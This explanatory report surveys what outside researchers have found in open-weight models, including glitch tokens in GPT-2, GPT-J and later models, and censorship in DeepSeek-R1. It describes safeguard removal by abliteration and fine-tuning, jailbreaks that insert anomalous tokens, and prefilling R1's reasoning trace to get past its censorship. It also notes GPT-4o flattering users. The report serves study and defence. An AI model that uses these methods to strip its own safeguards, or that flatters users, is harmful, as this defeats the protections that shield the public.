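# What outside researchers have found in open-weight AI models after release

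## What outsiders can do once a model's weights are public

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers set in training, for anyone to download. Examples include Meta's Llama models, OpenAI's gpt-oss models and, from China, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen models. Hobbyists, academics, journalists, security firms and government institutes have examined such models and reported odd words that make a model produce nonsense, political censorship, safeguards that are easy to defeat, insecure code, inflated performance claims and memorised passages from books. Supporters of open release treat these discoveries as one of its main benefits. Whether they are right depends on what outsiders can do with the weights, who does the work, and what happens after someone finds a flaw.

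### From weights to a chat model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. From a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. The weights are the numbers it uses in that computation. Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI, has a trillion weights, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford brief on Chinese open-weight models.

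In the first stage of training, a program feeds the model text, compares the model's predictions with the token that came next, and adjusts every weight slightly to make that token more probable. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model, which continues text plausibly and does little else. A base model given a question may reply with three more questions, because many web pages are lists of questions.

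Post-training is the later stage that turns a base model into a chat model. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers. Annotators then rate its outputs, and further training adjusts the weights to favour outputs that people rate highly. Developers also write their own attacks and train the model to refuse them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of general-purpose AI, describes these methods as useful but flawed. For instance, human approval is an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, so a model may learn to flatter its users.

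Post-training changes the same weights that pretraining set rather than adding a separate safety component, so anyone who holds the weights can change them again. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards.

Few developers publish more than the weights. Most open-weight releases are not "open source" in the strict sense, which would also require the training code and data, under a licence with few restrictions. Outsiders can establish what a model does, but they often have to guess which training data or post-training step made it do so.

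### The downloaded copy and the hosted service

Most people use AI through a hosted service, where the model runs on a company's servers and customers reach it through an app or a programming interface. The company can filter both users' requests and the model's answers, monitor traffic, and close accounts.

These controls make testing harder. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that filters can hide what the underlying model can do, and that limits on the number of requests can leave a tester with too few answers for a statistically sound result. A safety researcher's requests for dangerous material also look much like a criminal's, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that enforcement against misuse can hinder legitimate research.

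A downloaded model runs without any filters built into its developer's app. A developer may publish filters alongside the weights, but Casper and colleagues call them trivial to disable. Tests on a downloaded copy therefore measure the bare model, which may behave worse than the same model inside the app. When an app refuses a political question, the refusal may come from a filter, and only a local copy can show whether the weights contain censorship, as DeepSeek-R1's did.

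Researchers who keep a local copy of a model can also repeat an experiment on the same version. A company can change a hosted model from one week to the next, so a researcher repeating an earlier experiment on it may be testing something different. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, counts it as an advantage of open weights that no provider can change or retire the model its own researchers and everyone else work from.

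### The tests that publication makes possible

A black-box test uses only a model's inputs and outputs, while a white-box test also inspects its weights or internal activations. Charnock and colleagues add a "grey-box" level in between, for partial access such as seeing token probabilities. Most outside evaluators of commercial models work at the black-box end, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a study of third-party assessment at AI companies.

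Public weights help researchers even if they only prompt the model. Anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can send it as many prompts as the computer can process, without an account that could be banned. If it is a reasoning model, they can read its whole reasoning trace, the text it generates before its answer. Hosted services also allow prompting, within their quotas, filters and terms of use, and that is enough to find many flaws.

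Reading token probabilities greatly reduces the prompting needed to measure how likely an answer is. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. If an answer has three tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.1, the answer has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. A tester who can only collect answers would need about a thousand attempts to see it once, but one who can read the probabilities can calculate its likelihood in a single pass, and can do the same for answers far too rare to turn up by chance. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) notes that some hosted services return probabilities with the text. Others return only the text.

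Outsiders can also examine and change a model's embeddings and activations. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token when it enters the model, and activations are the numbers the model computes from it in each layer. Testers can search the embeddings for tokens that look out of place. They can record activations while a model handles true and false statements, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. They can also overwrite activations as the model runs and see how its answer changes. Charnock and colleagues cite studies in which attacks of this sort exposed capabilities that prompting had missed. They argue that companies could offer similar tools for closed models without releasing the weights, but ordinary customers of hosted services don't get them.

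Researchers can subtract the weights of one model from those of a related model with the same architecture, because each weight in one has a counterpart in the other. Moonshot published Kimi K2 in a base version and a chat version, so the difference between them is the net effect of post-training. Hosted services don't permit this because they don't release the weights. Subtraction produces a trillion small differences that researchers still have to interpret, and a flaw already present in both versions cancels out.

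The last technique is to train the model further. A tester might do this to find out whether a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack has the knowledge to do so. If a little training brings the knowledge out, the model already had it. Hosted services sometimes allow further training too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists OpenAI's GPT-5 among models that customers could train on their own data through the company's interface, and Casper and colleagues note that several demonstrations of weakened safeguards used such interfaces. But the company can monitor this training and decides which methods to offer.

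Anyone who has a model's weights can edit them directly instead of training the model further. In "abliteration", they typically compare the model's activations on requests it refuses with those on requests it answers, isolate the pattern that accompanies refusal, and change the weights so that the model can no longer produce that pattern. A search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, returns more than 8,000 entries, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Researchers can learn how shallow refusal training is from how easily it is removed, but the same edit also gives everyone else a model that does not refuse.

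For some flaws, access to the weights is probably a decisive advantage over black-box testing. Charnock and colleagues report that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that somebody has planted in a model and that appear only in response to a specific input. It is less clear whether access to the weights is enough to find them, and the trading firm Jane Street has tested this in a public contest.

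Hardware and timing limit all outside research on open-weight models. At one byte per weight, a trillion-weight model takes up about a terabyte of memory, far more than a home computer has, so amateurs tend to work on smaller models or rent machines. Unless the developer gave them early access, outside researchers can start only after the model is public. They then have no deadline, whereas outside evaluators of closed models often get a few days before launch, or about a week in the case of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues.

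### Who does the testing

Meinhardt and colleagues describe the people who adapt open models as ranging from "bedroom tinkerers to large global firms", and those who find flaws are about as varied. Hobbyists work from curiosity and for the regard of other hobbyists. They have no obligations to the developer and publish quickly, often before anyone has checked the work. Academics have reviewers and careers to consider, so they work more slowly and carefully and favour results new enough to publish. Open weights matter a good deal to academics. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek-R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the best then available.

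Mindgard, a firm that helps organisations defend their AI systems, spent a week breaking the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and then published an account of the bomb-making and chemical-weapon instructions the model produced. The demonstration may be sound, but it also advertises the firm's services, and a security firm has little reason to publish the attacks that failed. To judge such a report, readers need the method, the number of attempts and some comparison with other models.

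Rival developers have the expertise and computing power to test one another's models thoroughly, and they have the most obvious motive to find fault. Anthropic, which does not release the weights of its Claude models, has had to deny that it wants open models banned to protect its own business.

State institutes that test AI have no product to sell, but they answer to governments. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the American government's main body for testing AI. Meinhardt and colleagues report that CAISI has found many leading models perform differently under independent testing than in their developers' own results. Developers are unlikely to run this kind of check on themselves. CAISI also tests Chinese models on behalf of an administration that has considered sanctions against Chinese laboratories, so its choice of models and comparisons deserves scrutiny. In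 the founding statement for Britain's equivalent, originally called the AI Safety Institute, the UK government argued that only governments can run evaluations that bear on national security, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. As a result, outsiders may be unable to repeat some of the most serious tests.

These interests don't make a finding false, but they affect which models get attention and which results are published. A flaw that several kinds of tester report independently is better supported than one reported only in a single vendor's blog post.

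### The claim that flaws will be found and remedied

Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), published on 24 July, is the most prominent statement of the argument for open release. More than 70 companies signed it at first, including Nvidia and Google. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August, and Microsoft closed the list at more than 270.

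The signatories make many economic points and a short safety argument. They write that open models "allow vulnerabilities to be discovered and remediated across many teams". They compare this with open-source software, where public inspection has often proved safer than secrecy, and add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

The letter had a political purpose. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was weighing action against open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). There was also a commercial interest, since wider use of open models could lift sales of chips from companies such as Nvidia, as Shepard (2026) observed in *Fortune*. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products,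 also signed.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied within days. He agreed with much of the letter and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He disputed the claim that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop, and thought the opposite at least as likely. He wants compulsory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. His company competes with open models, and both he and the signatories were making predictions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious than either, saying that wider access makes it more likely that people will identify harmful flaws, "though this is not guaranteed".

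The comparison with software is weaker for fixing flaws than for finding them. When OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025, outsiders soon found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version on its servers, which removed the faulty one for everyone. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August. Casper and colleagues, who draw this contrast, put its downloads at more than 3 million a month. A developer can publish a corrected model and a site such as Hugging Face can take the old one down, but neither can change or delete the copies on other people's machines. The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after release.

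Old copies of open-weight models stay in circulation, as do old copies of open-source software, much of which goes unpatched for years. But a software patch usually changes a few identifiable lines, whereas repairing a model generally means more training, which can disturb behaviour that was fine before. A capable team can retrain its own copy of an open-weight model without waiting for the developer, which isn't possible with a hosted service. Most users can't retrain a model, so for them a published finding is a warning that helps only if they hear of it and act on it.

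Mindgard told Moonshot about the flaw in Kimi K2.6 but had received no reply when CBS News reported the story. Even if Moonshot had released a corrected version, every existing copy would have kept the flaw until its owner chose to replace it.

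## Anomalous tokens in GPT-2, GPT-J and later models

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI began publishing in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and several dozen of them don't work properly. The first detailed account came about four years later, on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, had been sorting the tokens of GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021 with the same vocabulary, into groups of related words. Their method places a number of centres among the tokens' embeddings and assigns each token to the nearest centre. To see what a group had in common, they looked up the token closest to its centre, expecting a typical word. They kept getting the same few strings, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". (The space at the front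 of the first two is part of the token.)

In GPT-J, these tokens lie very close to the average of all 50,257 embeddings. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) reported that " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 0.063 from that average, while a typical token is 1.003 from it. The odd tokens were also close to the average in the smallest GPT-2 model, but in the largest, GPT2-xl, they were among the farthest from it.

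The researchers searched the web for the strings and found nothing useful, so they asked ChatGPT about them. When they told it to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". An older hosted model, GPT-3-davinci-instruct-beta, replied that it could not hear the request or gave insults such as "You're a jerk", and it sometimes answered " guiActiveUn" with "You are a banana."

Rumbelow and Watkins then tested the entire vocabulary by asking the GPT-3 model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens, and discarded those it repeated correctly. They gave the remaining few thousand to ChatGPT in lists of 50, which left 374. They judged 241 of these "merely confused", such as "ignty", which ChatGPT completed to "sovereignty". They called the other 133 "truly weird".

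The insults came from hosted models, while GPT-2 and GPT-J, which weren't trained to follow instructions, mostly gave bland evasions, although GPT2-xl occasionally called itself the most powerful being in the world. To test them fairly, Rumbelow and Watkins showed each model three examples of a string followed by its copy, and then one of 85 anomalous tokens. The smallest GPT-2 copied 18 of the tokens, GPT2-xl copied 43 and GPT-J copied 17. Given 100 ordinary English words, they copied 82, 98 and 100. GPT-J also copied all 100 nonsense strings it was given, so the tokens' unfamiliar look can't explain its failures.

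By 14 February 2023 ChatGPT had stopped responding abnormally to anomalous tokens, apparently because OpenAI had patched it. Downloaded copies of GPT-2 and GPT-J still have the flaw.

### Why a model never learns some of its own tokens

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, and developers usually build it before they train the model. The common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a sample of text into a new token, until the vocabulary reaches the planned size. The shorter pieces stay in the vocabulary after a merge, which is why both "GoldMagikarp" and " SolidGoldMagikarp" are tokens.

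SolidGoldMagikarp is the name of a Reddit user. Readers commenting on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* found the name, along with several other anomalous tokens, on the leaderboard of r/counting, a Reddit forum where people count upwards one number per comment. The most active members had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of comments. The readers suggested that these names appeared often enough in the tokenizer's sample to become tokens, and that OpenAI then filtered out comments containing little but a number before it trained the model. OpenAI has published neither the tokenizer's sample nor the model's training text, so the filtering is a guess.

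Training adjusts a token's input embedding only when the token appears in the text. If it never appears, its embedding keeps its random starting values, or shrinks towards zero if the developer uses weight decay, a common setting that reduces the weights slightly at each step. When a user types the token, the rest of the network receives values it was never trained to process.

The output side has the opposite problem. Each training step lowers the probability of every token that did not come next, so the model learns very thoroughly not to write tokens that never come next. GPT-2 uses the same embeddings for input and output ("tied" embeddings), while GPT-J has separate sets, which is probably part of the reason the odd tokens are in different places in different models.

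*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) provides the best evidence for this account. Land and Bartolo, who work at the AI company Cohere, tested 24 open-weight models, including Cohere's own. For each model, they selected the 2% of tokens that looked least trained and counted how many the model could not repeat.

| Model | Where its tokenizer came from | Tokens tested | Confirmed anomalous |
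|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Its own | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | 999 | 200 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2 | 999 | 103 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Its own, from the model's training data | 993 | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 993 | 178 |
| Llama 2 7B | Its own | 639 | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | OpenAI's GPT-4 tokenizer, extended | 2,540 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | OpenAI's GPT-4 tokenizer, extended | 2,966 | 2,450 |

GPT-NeoX and OLMo have almost the same vocabulary, but OLMo has almost eighteen times as many confirmed under-trained tokens. The makers of GPT-NeoX built the tokenizer and trained the model on one dataset, while OLMo's developers reused that tokenizer with different data. OLMo's training data is public, so Land and Bartolo could count how often each token occurred in it. The less often a token occurred, the less trained its embedding looked, across ten orders of magnitude in frequency.

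A small amount of text can create a bad token. The vocabulary of StarCoder2, a coding model with public tokenizer data, includes several Swiss German strings that came from a single file of Wordle solutions, with words sorted by dialect.

The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" complicates the Reddit story. It is on the confirmed list for GPT-J and Phi-2, which use GPT-2's vocabulary but were trained on other text. It is not on the list for GPT-2 itself, so GPT-2 may well have seen the name occasionally in training.

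### Testing a whole vocabulary

Land and Bartolo turned the search for anomalous tokens into a procedure that works on most open-weight models. The procedure converts each token's number to text and the text back to a number. If it gets a different number, no typed text can produce the token, and the procedure sets it aside. The token " SolidGoldMagikarp", number 43,453 in GPT-J's vocabulary, passes this check.

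Next comes a score for how little training the token received. GPT-J has separate input embeddings, so the score is the length of the token's input embedding, and the shortest are the most suspect. For a model with tied embeddings, the program averages the output embeddings of tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders, and measures how closely each token's embedding *e* points in the direction of that average *u*:

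score = 1 − (*e* · *u*) / (|*e*| |*u*|)

The score is 0 if the two point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles, so a low score is suspicious here too.

" SolidGoldMagikarp" is one of the 999 GPT-J tokens in the lowest 2%, so it goes on to the last step, where the program runs three prompts that make repetition almost inevitable. One describes a device that repeats its input exactly, shows the token going in and coming out nearly twenty times, and stops just before the next output. At that point, a model gives an ordinary token a high probability. GPT-J's probability for " SolidGoldMagikarp" stays below 1% on all three prompts, which confirms it as anomalous.

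Testing only the top 2% of tokens misses few anomalous ones. When Land and Bartolo ran the last step on all 49,575 eligible OLMo tokens, they confirmed 191, more than 90% of which were in the top 2%. All 24 models had some confirmed tokens, usually between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary.

In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues tested every token in three vocabularies, 182,517 in all, on seven models. Four were open-weight (two versions of Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Vicuna), and three were hosted by OpenAI, including GPT-4. Each model had to repeat the token, spell it out with hyphens and give its length. A token counted as a glitch if the model failed any of these tasks. The team found 7,895 glitch tokens, about 4% of the total.

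The GlitchHunter detector looks for anomalous tokens without testing every token in a model's vocabulary. Anomalous tokens tend to have similar embeddings, so it links tokens whose embeddings are close and divides the resulting network into clusters. It tests the clusters to decide which ones to examine further, then repeats the process on those. On eight open-weight models it needed 73% fewer queries than an exhaustive search. Up to 99.44% of the tokens it flagged were anomalous, but on average it found only 63.20% of all the anomalous tokens.

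*GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes a search method that makes no assumption about where anomalous tokens lie. The method looks for tokens that leave the model uncertain about what comes next. It measures this uncertainty by entropy, which is high when the model spreads probability over many possible next tokens. The search begins by asking the model to repeat a starting token and measuring the entropy of its prediction. It then uses the gradient, the direction in which entropy rises fastest, to estimate the entropy of the 32 nearest tokens. It tests the eight with the highest estimates, and the one with the highest measured entropy becomes the next starting point. A token must fail three differently worded repetition tests to count as anomalous.

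Across ten open-weight models, the first 1,000 guesses contained an average of 612 anomalous tokens, and the next 1,000 contained another 368. Wu and colleagues report that this is roughly 10% better than the best earlier methods. Computing gradients and measuring embeddings both require access to a model's weights. Asking a model to repeat a token doesn't, so Rumbelow and Watkins could test GPT-3 that way after finding a clue in open-weight models that there was something to test for.

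### DeepSeek, gpt-oss and the models of 2026

Once the method was widely known, a search could be done quickly. On 25 January 2025, five days after the release of DeepSeek-R1, a LessWrong user called henry posted *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (2025) and described it as the result of about a day of experiments. Willison (2025) summarised the test as telling the model to repeat a string and nothing else, applied to a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. DeepSeek's models sometimes treated " Nameeee" as an emoji and sometimes as a mathematical expression.

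Embeddings can also hold clues about training data that a developer has not disclosed. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it described their training data only in general terms. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card says that their tokenizer extends GPT-4o's. Within about two months, Finke (2025), in *What GPT-OSS leaks about OpenAI's training data*, had measured the length of the embeddings, found about 936 tokens with very short embeddings, and took those tokens to be unused. From the embeddings and from prompts to GPT-5, Finke concluded that OpenAI had trained GPT-5, a closed model, on phrases from adult websites.

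A reader objected that many things besides frequency affect an embedding's length, and that the argument assumes a particular kind of weight decay, which OpenAI has not confirmed using. The objection is reasonable. Embedding length did track frequency in the OLMo test, but Land and Bartolo also found that an earlier version of OLMo, trained without weight decay, did not show the pattern in its input embeddings. The vocabulary is also poor evidence of what a model was trained on. GPT-4o's includes a string that looks like an advertisement for a Chinese lottery app, which shows that the string was in the tokenizer's sample but not that the model was later trained on it. Finke's conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the book passages researchers have extracted word for word from Llama 3.1.

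Current releases still have anomalous tokens. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) tested the full vocabularies of ten open-weight models. Qwen3.8-27B failed to repeat 16,884 of its 248,320 tokens, the 31-billion-weight Gemma 4 failed on 21,740 of 262,144, and GLM-4.7-Flash failed on 12,204 of 154,880. These failures make up 7 to 8% of each vocabulary, compared with a typical 1% or less in 2024.

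Most of this apparent growth probably comes from changes in the test. Tang and colleagues counted a token as anomalous if the model failed to copy it exactly, and they tested every vocabulary entry, including fragments of characters that Land and Bartolo had excluded. The older test confirmed 53 tokens in Mistral 7B, and the newer one confirmed 3,058 in a slightly different version of the model. The headline totals in *GlitchPatch* are higher still because they include tokens that a model can repeat but cannot spell or give the length of. Language models are generally bad at counting letters, and in Mistral 7B 29% of the listed tokens fail only the length test. The count also depends on model size. Google's Gemma 2B and 7B share a vocabulary, but Land and Bartolo confirmed 3,161 anomalous tokens in the smaller model and 800 in the larger.

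The evidence for closed models is thinner. Tang and colleagues cite a user's bug report and a forum post about glitch tokens in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. The GPT-6 report describes ChatGPT repeating a token endlessly, which can happen for other reasons.

### Repairing a model from the outside

Earlier repairs changed the model by editing the embeddings of anomalous tokens or adding a small trained component. Companies that have already tested and deployed a model are reluctant to change it. Tang and colleagues instead changed the tokenizer so that it passed the pieces of an anomalous token to the model without merging them. This repaired 37% of the anomalous tokens in Llama 3.1 8B and 41% in Qwen3.8. But it also broke some good tokens, because the tokenizer has to form the anomalous "rastructure", for example, before it can form "Infrastructure". Both models had more failures overall than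 before.

GlitchPatch replaces bad tokens after the tokenizer has run, without changing the tokenizer itself. For each bad token, it searches in advance for sequences of good tokens that spell exactly the same text. It ranks these sequences with a quick estimate, tries up to eight in full prompts, and tests the best one on new prompts. If that sequence passes, GlitchPatch stores it in a table. When a user's text contains the bad token, GlitchPatch substitutes the stored sequence before the input reaches the model, leaving all other tokens unchanged.

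On average this repaired 85.10% of the anomalous tokens in the ten models, against 70.73% for the best earlier method. Tang and colleagues also designed the test that produced these figures. On practical tasks, such as answering questions about a name or copying it correctly, accuracy on text with anomalous tokens rose from 45.2% to 67.8%. Each table works for only one version of one model, so anyone who trains the model further has to build a new table, which takes up to about two hours on eight data-centre chips.

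### How much the flaw matters

Most people will rarely come across an anomalous token, because strings missing from the training data tend to be rare elsewhere too. Those who do may not know what went wrong. Li and colleagues asked an OpenAI model about the games studio Nitrome and got a sensible answer. When they deleted the space before the name, which turned "TheNitrome" into a single token, the model talked about curry. A company whose product name or database field is such a token would have a persistent bug.

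A more serious possibility is that attackers use anomalous tokens deliberately. Land and Bartolo warned that these tokens could disrupt AI agents that read outside documents, or push a model past its safeguards. Tang and colleagues inserted them into 1,000 harmful requests per model and got unsafe answers to 23.4%. After the repair, the rate fell to 6.1%. The finding matters mainly for hosted services, because an attacker who has downloaded a model can remove its safeguards more directly.

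Anomalous tokens have also provided evidence of where a model came from. Land and Bartolo found that a closed model from the French company Mistral could not repeat strings that are anomalous in Llama 2, which supported a suspicion that Mistral had built it from Llama 2.

After Land and Bartolo told the Gemma team about tokens that typed text could not produce, Google released a corrected tokenizer. Land and Bartolo also traced a set of broken emoji tokens to open-source software for processing Wikipedia pages, and its maintainers accepted their fix. Neither repair required retraining a model, because the faults were in files and code.

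Outsiders could search for this flaw exhaustively because a vocabulary is a finite list. Anyone can test all 50,257 of GPT-2's tokens, or all 248,320 of Qwen3.8's. When a fault depends on a combination of tokens, testing every possibility quickly becomes impractical. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 2.5 billion sequences of two tokens and 127 trillion of three, and a backdoor trigger can be a whole sentence.

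## Censorship inside DeepSeek-R1's weights

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, and a week later the company's chatbot was the most downloaded app in Apple's App Store. Many new users asked it about the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989. Meyer (2025) reported in *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot* that the app began typing an account of the massacre, then deleted it and wrote "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope." When asked about the suppression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, the app wrote paragraphs on human rights violations, then replaced them with the same message.

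A model can't take back text it has already written, so another program had to be deleting the answers. Many people concluded that the censorship existed only in DeepSeek's hosted service and that a downloaded copy would answer freely. Meyer's test seemed to support them. On a MacBook Pro, an eight-billion-parameter version of R1 answered questions about Tiananmen, the Uyghurs and Xi Jinping. It declined to answer only when he asked whether Xi had done any bad things, though it answered the same question about Donald Trump. But Human Rights in China's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line* relayed a user's report that their local copy repeated propaganda lines.

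Both reports could be accurate, because people were using the name R1 for a hosted service, a very large model and a family of small models.

### Separating the service from the model

DeepSeek's hosted service adds a filter to the model, described in an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). After each round of conversation, a program checks the user's question against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the question and answer to DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, along with eleven safety standards. The service uses V3's review to decide whether to retract the exchange. Because the review comes after the answer, users can see text that later disappears.

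One of the standards requires answers to comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations". The appendix presents the filter as a safety measure and doesn't mention Tiananmen, so the filter's connection to the political deletions is an inference. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that China requires AI developers to uphold "Core Socialist Values", which makes the inference fairly safe. DeepSeek recommends that other companies offering R1 to customers build a similar filter.

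The full R1 model has 671 billion weights, far too many for a laptop, so DeepSeek also released six smaller models with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion weights. It made them by distillation, training existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples so that they would pick up R1's way of reasoning. Someone who ran "R1" on a laptop, as Meyer did, was almost certainly running one of these smaller models, which had received most of their training at Alibaba or Meta.

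To find out whether R1's own weights contained censorship, a tester had to send questions to the full model on a server that didn't use DeepSeek's filter.

### Promptfoo's 1,360 prompts

The AI security firm Promptfoo published the first large count of questions censored by R1 on 28 January, eight days after the model's release, according to The Washington Times (2025). In *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek*, Webster says he wrote questions on subjects that the Chinese Communist Party was likely to censor, such as Taiwanese independence and the Cultural Revolution. He then used software to generate more, for a total of 1,360 prompts, about 20 per subject. He sent them to R1 through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to companies that host models.

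Webster noticed that R1 often replied with a canned nationalist statement and no reasoning trace. As a quick measure, he counted every reply without a trace as censored, and about 85% of the prompts got such replies. He said most of the other prompts weren't specific enough to China.

The test had two weaknesses. Webster didn't say which company's servers answered the requests, so the count alone can't rule out interference by a host, though the canned statements looked quite different from the app's deletions, which suggests that they came from the model. The other weakness was the prompts. One asked for ways around media restrictions to broadcast pro-independence messages in Taipei, which a cautious model might refuse for reasons unrelated to China. When other researchers later gave Promptfoo's prompts to o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, it refused around 83% of them.

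Promptfoo sells testing software, but Webster published the prompts and settings, so others could easily repeat and criticise the work. He also found that he could often get around the censorship just by leaving out the reference to China or asking for fiction. He guessed that DeepSeek had done the minimum needed to satisfy the authorities.

### R1dacted and the problem of selected prompts

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), who tried Promptfoo's prompts on o3-mini in *R1dacted*, wanted a set of questions that only R1 would refuse. They began with 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet and that China Digital Times, an independent news organisation, had archived. From these they identified 96 sensitive subjects. They collected questions on these subjects from Reddit and Twitter, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write another 1,164.

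They then dropped any questions that o3-mini, GPT-4o or a small Llama model flagged as harmful, asked R1 the rest, and kept only the ones it censored. This left 10,030 English prompts.

R1 censors 100% of these prompts because the team discarded every prompt that R1 answered. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often R1 censors ordinary questions, including those about China. The collection can show whether other models respond to the same prompts in the same way.

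| Model | Censored replies to the 10,030 prompts |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100%, by selection |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.4% |
| Four Qwen models distilled from R1 | 0.26% to 0.30% |
| Llama 8B distilled from R1 | 0.25% |
| Llama 70B distilled from R1 | 0.15% |

DeepSeek built R1 from the base version of V3, so the gap between them suggests that much of the censorship came from R1's own post-training. But the gap is exaggerated because Naseh and colleagues chose the prompts on which R1 did worst, and any other model would probably have done better on them.

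Many laptop users thought R1 was uncensored because they were running distilled models, which had inherited little of its censorship. To test whether distillation could pass censorship on, the team trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples and mixed in some of R1's canned answers about Taiwan. With just 30 of those answers, the model censored its responses to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its maths and science scores changed little. It also began censoring other Chinese subjects. Since so few examples had such a large effect, DeepSeek's distillation data probably contained very little political material.

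The paper also has some evidence on how often R1 censors questions that were not selected because it censored them. About 1,030 of GPT-4o's 1,164 questions passed both filters, so R1 must have censored at least 88% of them. In a separate test, the team had another OpenAI model write 30 new questions for each of the 96 subjects and kept all 2,880, regardless of how R1 responded. R1 censored every question on 66 subjects and more than 90% of the questions on 86. The lowest rate was two-thirds, for the Great Leap Forward. These rates apply only to direct questions about subjects that Chinese censors had already singled out.

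Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, got a very different result using the same archive. In February and March 2025, they used DeepSeek's own API to ask R1, in Mandarin, to comment on each of 646 topics from the archive as a social issue in China. Twelve prompts got no answer, four of them because the service blocked the request with the message "Content Exists Risk". On another 72, R1's trace discussed the topic but its answer used none of the prompt's key terms. R1 also wrote a relevant trace for all the remaining prompts, whereas the R1dacted prompts almost always produced an empty one.

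Part of the difference comes from the measure Qiu and colleagues used, which would count an answer as uncensored if it repeated the government's position in the words of the question. That doesn't explain why the traces were there. The wording of the prompts may have mattered. Naseh and colleagues saw no censorship when they asked R1 to summarise or translate the deleted articles, so direct questions seem to trigger it far more reliably than other requests. DeepSeek may also run R1 with different settings on its own servers. Qiu and colleagues tested the hosted service, so they couldn't tell whether the model or the service had removed the missing material.

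R1's censorship rate also varied by language. Naseh and colleagues used GPT-4o to translate their 10,030 prompts, and R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. They suggest that DeepSeek may have put less effort into censorship training in the languages with lower rates.

They also found that the censorship of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, was mostly in the service rather than the weights. The model clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 prompts when they ran the weights, but it was much stricter in Alibaba's own web chatbot. The early theory about DeepSeek was therefore roughly right for QwQ-32B.

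### What the empty trace means

In the R1dacted collection, 97.3% of R1's censored replies were canned positive statements about China, and the rest were plain refusals. R1 gave both without reasoning. Ollama's *r1-1776*, a download page for a retrained version of the model, gives an example in which somebody asked how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price. R1 ignored the question and recited China's official position on Taiwan.

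Anyone running R1 on their own machine can write the start of its reasoning trace, because the model doesn't distinguish between its own words and inserted ones. Naseh and colleagues began the trace with a phrase that R1 often uses to open its reasoning, and repeated the phrase if R1 still skipped its reasoning. R1 then reasoned through and answered 97.86% of the prompts it had censored. On 202 of the remaining 215, it reasoned but still refused or gave a canned answer.

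The information was therefore still in the weights. DeepSeek's post-training had taught R1 to skip its reasoning and give a prepared answer, but had removed little of what R1 had learned about the subjects.

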